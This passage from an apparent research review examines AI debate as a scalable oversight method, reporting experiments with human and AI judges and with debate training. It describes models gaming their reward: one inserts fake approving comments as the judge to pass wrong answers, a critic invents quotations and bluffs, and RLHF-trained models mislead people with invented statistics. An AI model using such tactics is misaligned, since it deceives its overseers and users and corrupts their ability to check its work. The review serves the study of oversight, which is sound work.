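| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 88% is close to the 89% that people had achieved on similar questions with the story in front of them.

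GPT-4 is the exception in the table, probably because it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. When it was the consultant and argued for a wrong answer, judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a person argued for one. It also debated badly, often reusing the same quotations. An opponent adds little when false arguments are this easy to spot, but today's models are much better at defending false answers.

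Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the selection helped the true side more than the false one, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested how much of debate's benefit came from hidden text. It used AI judges on nine sets of questions, only three of which came with an article that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only when there was a hidden article, and even then judges did better if they could read the article themselves. On mathematics, coding, logic and general knowledge, debate had a small advantage over unaided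 answers or none. Much of the early success therefore came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, which is useful but doesn't require the judge to be good at weighing arguments.

The same study let models choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced judges equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When the model faced an opponent, judges were slightly less likely to accept a right answer but much more likely to reject a wrong one.

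### People who start out right or wrong

Two later studies asked judges for an answer both before and after the debate, which makes it possible to separate the mistakes that debate corrects from those it causes.

In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten topics. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then dropped it as unworkable. Each debater defended one statement for three rounds, using up to 100 words per round.

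Judges also said whether they believed a more general claim, such as that supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges were right about the general claim and half were wrong. The study includes 507 human judgments across five experiments, but the main debate result is based on 92 people and the consultancy result on 80.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had stronger opinions. Two copies of GPT-4o debated whether claims about it were true. One claim was that droplets carrying the virus had been found to travel through air conditioning. The debaters had reference sources, but the judge saw only what they cited from them. Half of the 68 people recruited held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that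 vaccines and masks didn't work. They completed 448 consultancy sessions, and 51 of them went on to judge 448 debates.

In the next table, the last two rows follow from the numbers of changed answers that the studies report.

| | Carro: debate | Carro: consultancy | Rahman: debate | Rahman: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% | 70.1% | 60.0% |
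| Wrong answers corrected | 35% | 41% | 45% | 46% |
| Right answers abandoned | 11% | 44% | 15% | 31% |

Debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did, but it led far fewer people to give up right answers. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that a lone adviser can move unsure people towards a falsehood about as easily as towards the truth. In the COVID-19 study, consultants who argued against a judge's correct answer changed it 51% of the time.

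Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate. After a debate, confidence was somewhat informative about accuracy. About 28% of judgments had a confidence of at least 85, and 75% of those were right, compared with 61% overall.

### How solid are the gains for people?

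The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the final figure is modest. Random guessing could easily have produced 53 correct answers from 92 people, and because the group started below 50%, guessing would also have raised its accuracy. However, guessing wouldn't explain why people who started out wrong were about three times as likely to switch as people who started out right, so the debates did give them some help in telling the statements apart.

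Debate also left a large gap between people with true and false general beliefs. After people read the debate, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among those with the true belief, and from 20% to 44% among those with the false belief that supersonic aircraft or similar developments didn't exist.

Carro and colleagues tested whether the effect carries over to related questions. Some people read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same topic, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, which isn't clearly better than chance either. The researchers suggest that the benefit transfers, but the experiment leaves the question open.

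The COVID-19 study has more data but a different weakness. Rahman and colleagues picked the 51 debate judges from the consultancy group partly because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had also had more practice by then. They began the debates only slightly more accurate than the full group had been in consultancy, so they didn't know much more about the subject, but careful people may be harder to talk out of a right answer. This selection could explain some of debate's ten-point lead over consultancy.

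Debate's lead over consultancy also depended on the judges' views. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy lowered it from 63% to 56% for mainstream judges but raised it from 59% to 64% for sceptics. So sceptics ended up only 4.7 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

### AI judges with no hidden text

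Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to eight AI judges. In one version, the judges had no assigned belief. In others, a prompt gave them the true or the false general belief and told them to judge from that perspective. Each entry in the table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after the debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned the true belief | Assigned the false belief |
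|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 89.9 → 95.0 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 → 62.8 | 81.0 → 70.0 | 25.2 → 32.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 → 47.5 | 77.0 → 62.0 | 11.3 → 17.5 |
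| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 → 58.6 | 81.5 → 74.1 | 44.7 → 13.5 |

With no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, just short of significance (p = 0.068). It also fell with consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Gemma fell by 25 points, the only significant decline after a debate.

The stronger models had little room to improve, because they already knew most of the facts. The three small models had room but lost accuracy, mainly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. A judge this sensitive to order can lose accuracy even if both debaters reason perfectly.

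The results with assigned beliefs are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 moved further towards whichever belief its prompt contained, so debate made it more accurate when that belief was correct and less accurate when it was false. But the prompt also included an instruction not to rely on general knowledge, so GPT-5.2 may have been following instructions rather than failing to identify which debater was right. The results are therefore weak evidence of how debate would affect a person who sincerely held a false belief.

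In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, about the same as people. This rose to 78.5% when GPT-4o played a particular human judge and the debaters knew that person's background and beliefs. Nobody has explained why playing a person should help. The debaters' sources may have given these judges new information, as the hidden articles did in the earlier experiments.

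### When the debater is abler than the judge

Debaters with no hidden text can still help a judge by being more capable than the judge. Carro and colleagues suggest that the gap in ability has to be moderate, because the judge learns nothing new if it is too small and can't evaluate the arguments if it is too large. The decline of the small models fits this idea, but the contrast between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't. GPT-5.2 was the one that gained, although it is stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and so closer to the debaters in ability.

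Elasky and colleagues measured the gap more directly in the May 2026 study of weak judges. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see everything the debaters had seen, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

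The score is macro-F1, scaled here from 0 to 100. It averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves instead of summarizing what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
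|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

With the larger Qwen pair, the gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't produce the same gain, so extra computing power alone doesn't explain it.

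The three pairs that gained met both conditions mentioned earlier: the critic was better than the unaided judge, and the judge checked the critic's objections. The other two pairs met neither, so the study can't show which condition matters more.

When debate helped, it did so largely by reducing how often judges approved wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. For example, a critic could name an input that made a program fail, and the judge could then work through it. Few political or historical claims can be tested this easily.

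Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's first response reached the same verdict as those who read the whole debate. Rebuttals could still help against fallacies, since there may have been few to expose here. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, so neither debater had to defend a position it judged false.

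### Do panels judge better?

Voudouris and colleagues propose that several judges might correct one another's mistakes. To test voting by people, Carro and colleagues sorted the verdicts of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, rather than convening real juries.

| Method | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

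Both gains are significant (p = 0.028). Weighted voting had the highest accuracy of any method tested with people, but its lead over a simple majority was only two groups out of 72.

Voting adds less than the 19-point rise suggests, since the individuals in these groups improved by 13 points on average. Voting enlarged that gain because it amplifies both good and bad judgment. Across the experiments that supplied the groups, 58.6% of individual verdicts were right after the debate. If three such people erred independently, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, close to the observed 62.5%. Voting therefore seems to give a real but small benefit, about four points over a single judge.

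Voting also couldn't overcome a belief that most of the group shared. When most members started with the false general belief, the majority vote after the debate was right 42% of the time, compared with 83% when most started with the true one.

Discussing the debate didn't clearly improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, groups of two to four talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose by five points. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

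No panel method significantly improved AI judges' accuracy over the whole process. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% under majority voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% under weighted voting. Panels of seven did no better. When panels of three had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%.

These low scores are partly due to the design. The researchers assigned the false belief to the majority in half of the panels and the true belief in the other half, so a panel whose members stuck to their assigned beliefs would be right half the time. The results are weak evidence of how a panel of models would do with no assigned beliefs.

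The panels are more useful for studying how judges influence one another. In panels made up of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely as one in the majority to change its answer. Minority judges were no less likely to switch when they were right. The next table compares how often minority judges with the true belief gave up a correct answer and how often those with the false belief adopted one.

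| Panel | Correct answer abandoned | Correct answer adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities yielded to the majority more often than incorrect ones, but this difference isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The pattern reversed in the mixed panels, and the contrast between uniform and mixed panels is clear when there are seven judges.

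The debate lowered the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 61.3% to 58.3%, and discussion then raised it to 64.3%, a net gain of only three percentage points. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic descriptions in their prompts, so it isn't certain that the variety of models made the difference.

### What the experiments can show about fallacies

These experiments show that debate can help people despite whatever fallacies the debaters used. But none of the experiments counted or removed the fallacies, so they can't show how much more accurate the judges would have been without fallacies.

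Carro and colleagues somewhat encouraged their debaters to use dubious arguments by telling them to combine logical reasoning with persuasive rhetoric and by making winning the main objective. In the debate about supersonic flight, the model defending the false statement argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. This assumes that there were no working supersonic airliners, which was the point in dispute. The model defending the true statement also made a bad argument, which could have led a judge to the right verdict. It said that a ban in 1973 had constrained a functioning market, although it had just said that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976.

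Rahman and colleagues had two models label the persuasive strategies in their debates. The most common strategy was presenting conflicting evidence, which the models found in 67% of debates. Appeals to empathy or psychological needs were rare. Debaters pointed out an inconsistency or fallacy in only 7% to 8% of debates. That is how often debaters made the accusation, not how often they committed fallacies, so either there were few fallacies to point out or opponents left most of them unchallenged.

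The best evidence on what misleads judges comes from Michael and colleagues, who examined each debate that ended in a wrong verdict. The percentages they report correspond to 24 debates, and a debate could have several causes of error. In 11, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In nine, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in seven, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. Rhetoric and style swayed the judge in only two. Judges seem to have missed good arguments more often than they fell for showy language, though fallacies may have contributed to some of the other errors, since false intuitions often make fallacies convincing.

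Judges in those debates also knew which quotations were genuine, a safeguard that many other debates lack. This meant a debater couldn't invent a supporting passage the way the persuader in LoFa invented scientific reports. A debater could still quote selectively, but the opponent could reply with the rest of the passage. In the debates by Carro and colleagues, judges had no such check on the facts.

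The difference between the studies affects how much harm a fallacy could do. If only the dishonest side gained the roughly nine points that Liu and colleagues measured for unanswered manipulative tactics, human judges' accuracy would fall from 88% to 79% in Khan and colleagues' debates and from 58% to 49% in Carro and colleagues'. The real effect could be smaller, because the debates already contained some rhetoric and an opponent might expose the fallacy.

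## Does training models to win make their arguments more misleading?

Training models to convince a judge can make their arguments more misleading, especially when they have no opponent. Models trained on human approval became better at defending wrong answers, and choosing the most persuasive replies in political conversations lowered accuracy. In an August 2026 experiment, adding a critic kept the judge accurate for longer, but the critic also learned to mislead the judge. None of these studies counted fallacies before and after training, so it is unknown whether training makes fallacies more common.

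### What the reward reinforces

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the score comes from a judge, training favours whatever convinces that judge.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem, all of them wrong. The judge rejects six, scoring them 0, and accepts the two that cite a nonexistent theorem, scoring them 1. A common form of training compares each score with the group's average, here 0.25. The accepted solutions are 0.75 above the average and the others 0.25 below it, so the model learns to cite invented theorems. If the judge had looked for the theorem and rejected those two solutions as well, all eight scores would have been equal, and training would not have favored the false citations.

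This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model can learn to mislead without being told to, whereas Liu and colleagues instructed models to use fallacies in the detective-story debates.

### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. Collecting human ratings for every attempt is too slow, so a second model usually learns to predict the ratings and supplies the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used this method to train a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained another model to write programs, rewarding it when its programs passed two simple tests like those human evaluators tend to write.

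People then evaluated answers and programs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each question, with access to the passage, and ten minutes for each program.

| Task | Source of the reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
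| Programs | Two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training models to win hardly changed how often they were right, but it made their mistakes much more convincing. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models' errors misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward for winning rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Before training, the question-answering model already invented evidence and made causal errors, but people often noticed. After training, its evidence looked more relevant, its arguments were more consistent and its causal fallacies were subtler. It defended one wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Wen and colleagues based these observations on examples, so training may have made fallacies harder to spot without making them more frequent.

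### Choosing the most persuasive replies

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with models that argued for an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and an AI fact-checker rated the models' claims.

The researchers tried two ways of making Llama models more persuasive. They trained the models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. They also used a second model to choose which of at least 12 possible replies to send, based on which it predicted would be most persuasive. The table also compares two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025.

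| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The second row shows what a reward for persuasion would favour, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from that reward, because choosing replies doesn't change the model. The GPT-4o comparison is weaker evidence because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the two versions and may not have aimed for persuasion.

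The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and other methods produced an estimated 22.5 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, or roughly seven inaccurate claims. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%, or roughly one inaccurate claim per conversation.

However, Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy was mostly a side effect of making more claims. Models that made more claims were more persuasive, but inaccurate claims had no additional effect. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

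*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found a similar trade-off in models trained to compete for sales, votes and attention on social media. Deception and disinformation increased even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Some examples are mild. In one, a news article reported at least 78 deaths, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

### Training debaters against each other

An opponent could make misleading arguments less rewarding by exposing them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested this with questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. At each turn, a small Llama model wrote two speeches for its assigned side. The researchers played out the debate from each speech, then trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side.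 They trained a consultant, which argues without an opponent, in a similar way.

The debater and the consultant both became more convincing after training. The debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. The consultant persuaded the judge about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge was no more accurate than before.

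After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultant seemed to quote less, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. When another model, GPT-4o, judged the arguments, its verdicts closely tracked the debater's progress but not the consultant's, so the consultant may have learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge it trained against.

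The judge benefited mostly from seeing both sides, rather than from the debaters' replies to each other. It was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when it read two consultants' cases side by side, and 77% with debate. In one sample debate, each side accused the other of misinterpreting a character's words, and a judge learns little from such accusations if it can't check them.

### The August 2026 experiment

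Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of debate training at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed fixed throughout training.

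In the version without debate, the model played Alice, who solved a problem. The judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was right, and her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play Bob, who criticised Alice's solution before the judge voted. If Alice's reward was 0.75, Bob's was 0.25.

Alice could choose her answer, as in the 2018 proposal, but Bob always gained when the judge rejected it. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge, and another told him to attack. Under both versions he conceded often early in training but rarely by the end, so the reward had overridden the instruction to be honest.

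The researchers knew the right answers but withheld them from training, so they could tell when the judge was being fooled. They measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

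Suppose Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 65 of her right answers and 10 of her wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.63. After more training, Alice still gets 70 right, but the judge now accepts 68 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Alice's average reward has risen from 0.75 to 0.93, although she is no better at mathematics. The judge's MCC has fallen to 0.25.

This is broadly what happened when Alice trained alone, except that her accuracy eventually fell too. With Bob, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

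### What "45% of the gap" means

The next table shows Alice's highest accuracy on problems that she hadn't trained on. The accuracy from training on the right answers is an approximate upper limit.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

The share of the gap that debate recovered is its gain over the judge alone, divided by the gain from using the right answers:

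(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

So the 45% represents only about two percentage points. It is also a rough estimate, based on three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the right answers.

In another way, the figure understates the benefit, because a developer without the right answers wouldn't know when Alice had peaked and might train her well past that point. That would be harmful with the judge alone but not with debate.

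Slower learning may explain some of the delay in hacking. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, so each step made smaller adjustments, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower learning alone wouldn't explain her higher peak.

### Fallacies or manipulation of the judge?

When Alice trained alone, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

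In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. A colleague knows only that letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice answered 128, because each of the first seven letters might or might not remain, but she assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 could also arrive later in the afternoon or have been typed already. Alice then added made-up remarks in which Bob found no flaws and the judge found her logic clean, and the real judge accepted her answer.

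Kenton and colleagues didn't classify such tactics as fallacies or count the fallacies. The table applies the usual definitions to what they describe.

| Tactic | Who used it | Fallacy or manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing approving comments as the judge or Bob | Alice | Manipulation, since the comments give no reason to accept the answer |
| Using authoritative language | Alice | Manipulation, unless she offers her confidence as a reason |
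| Skipping steps or making unjustified assumptions | Alice | Faulty reasoning, but an informal fallacy only in some cases, such as generalizing from a few examples |
| Objecting to ambiguities that don't affect the answer | Bob | Red herring |
| Inventing quotations | Bob | A lie, and also a straw man if he attributes the words to Alice and refutes them |
| Using capitals or declaring a flaw "irrefutable" | Bob | Manipulation |
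| Making accusations against Bob | Alice, in rebuttals | Ad hominem if she attacks him instead of his critique |

Alice's most common exploit was not a fallacy, so a fallacy rate would not have counted it. To know whether training has made arguments more misleading, researchers need to look for false claims and direct manipulation as well as fallacies.

When Alice trained with Bob, she stopped impersonating the judge but still took shortcuts. Some of Bob's critiques were the kind that debate relies on. In one problem, Alice gave a minimum value that no permitted numbers could produce. Bob pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected her answer.

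### A weaker judge and an added rebuttal

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Alice exploited this judge sooner when she trained alone. Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice reply to it helped more. With the rebuttal, her accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal did not help, probably because that judge was already performing well.

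Bob often bluffed and invented quotations when facing the weaker judge, and Alice used capital letters and accusations in her rebuttals, so better behaviour doesn't explain the better results. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it was given a rebuttal.

Showing the judge more material didn't by itself prevent exploitation. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster when it compared two of her solutions and chose the better one. Seeing cases side by side had helped the judge in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, but the consultants there hadn't been trained to win such comparisons.

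### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate training worked only when Bob's critiques were short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed in such runs. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but could also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error.

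In a separate test, Bob learned to tell right answers from wrong ones when the researchers rewarded that skill, so a lack of mathematical ability doesn't fully explain Bob's trouble. When they rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, Bob improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent 2026 experiment on easier mathematics problems. In that experiment, solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge. The critic made harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final speech, when its opponent could no longer reply.

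Accuracy can improve under such a judge because training compares solutions with one another. If the judge rejects 90% of correct solutions and 98% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive more reward on average. But the judge's verdicts would be a very poor guide to whether a particular solution was right.

Kenton and colleagues say the experiments came out differently partly because the other team's problems were easier and left its model little to learn. Their own word limits may also have mattered. The concurrent results are preliminary and come from a single set of training runs, so they don't settle which design choices prevent hacking.

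A critic's dishonesty matters less if nobody uses its arguments after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to keep only Alice's first answer, and they compare Bob, the critic, to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case he can whether or not it is true. Their plan wouldn't protect a person who reads the whole debate to decide what to believe.

### Contested questions and human judges

Mathematics gives honest debaters an advantage they may not have elsewhere. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training led her to solve the problems correctly anyway, presumably because correct solutions were easier to defend. On a contested political question, a judge may have no calculation to check, and a false dilemma or a moving story could be easier to defend than a careful answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments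 from sound ones in such cases.

Tricks may also transfer between subjects more easily than knowledge does. In the mathematics experiment, Alice's success with the judge carried over from training to new problems better than her success at getting the right answers did. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while each problem needs different mathematics. If so, a debater that learned to cite fake experts on one subject could do the same on many others.

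People would probably resist some of the exploits that worked on the AI judge. For example, a person is unlikely to mistake a comment in Alice's solution for their own verdict. But Wen and colleagues showed that a model can learn to mislead people by training against an automatic substitute for them. Results with AI judges could also be too pessimistic, since Carro and colleagues found that debates between untrained models helped people but not most AI judges.

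No one appears to have trained current models to debate contested questions before human judges. This would be slow because people would have to judge huge numbers of arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to supply most rewards, while people set the rules and audit the results. The auditors would then have to notice misleading arguments that an AI judge had missed. In Wen and colleagues' study, people with three minutes per answer approved most of the trained model's wrong answers.
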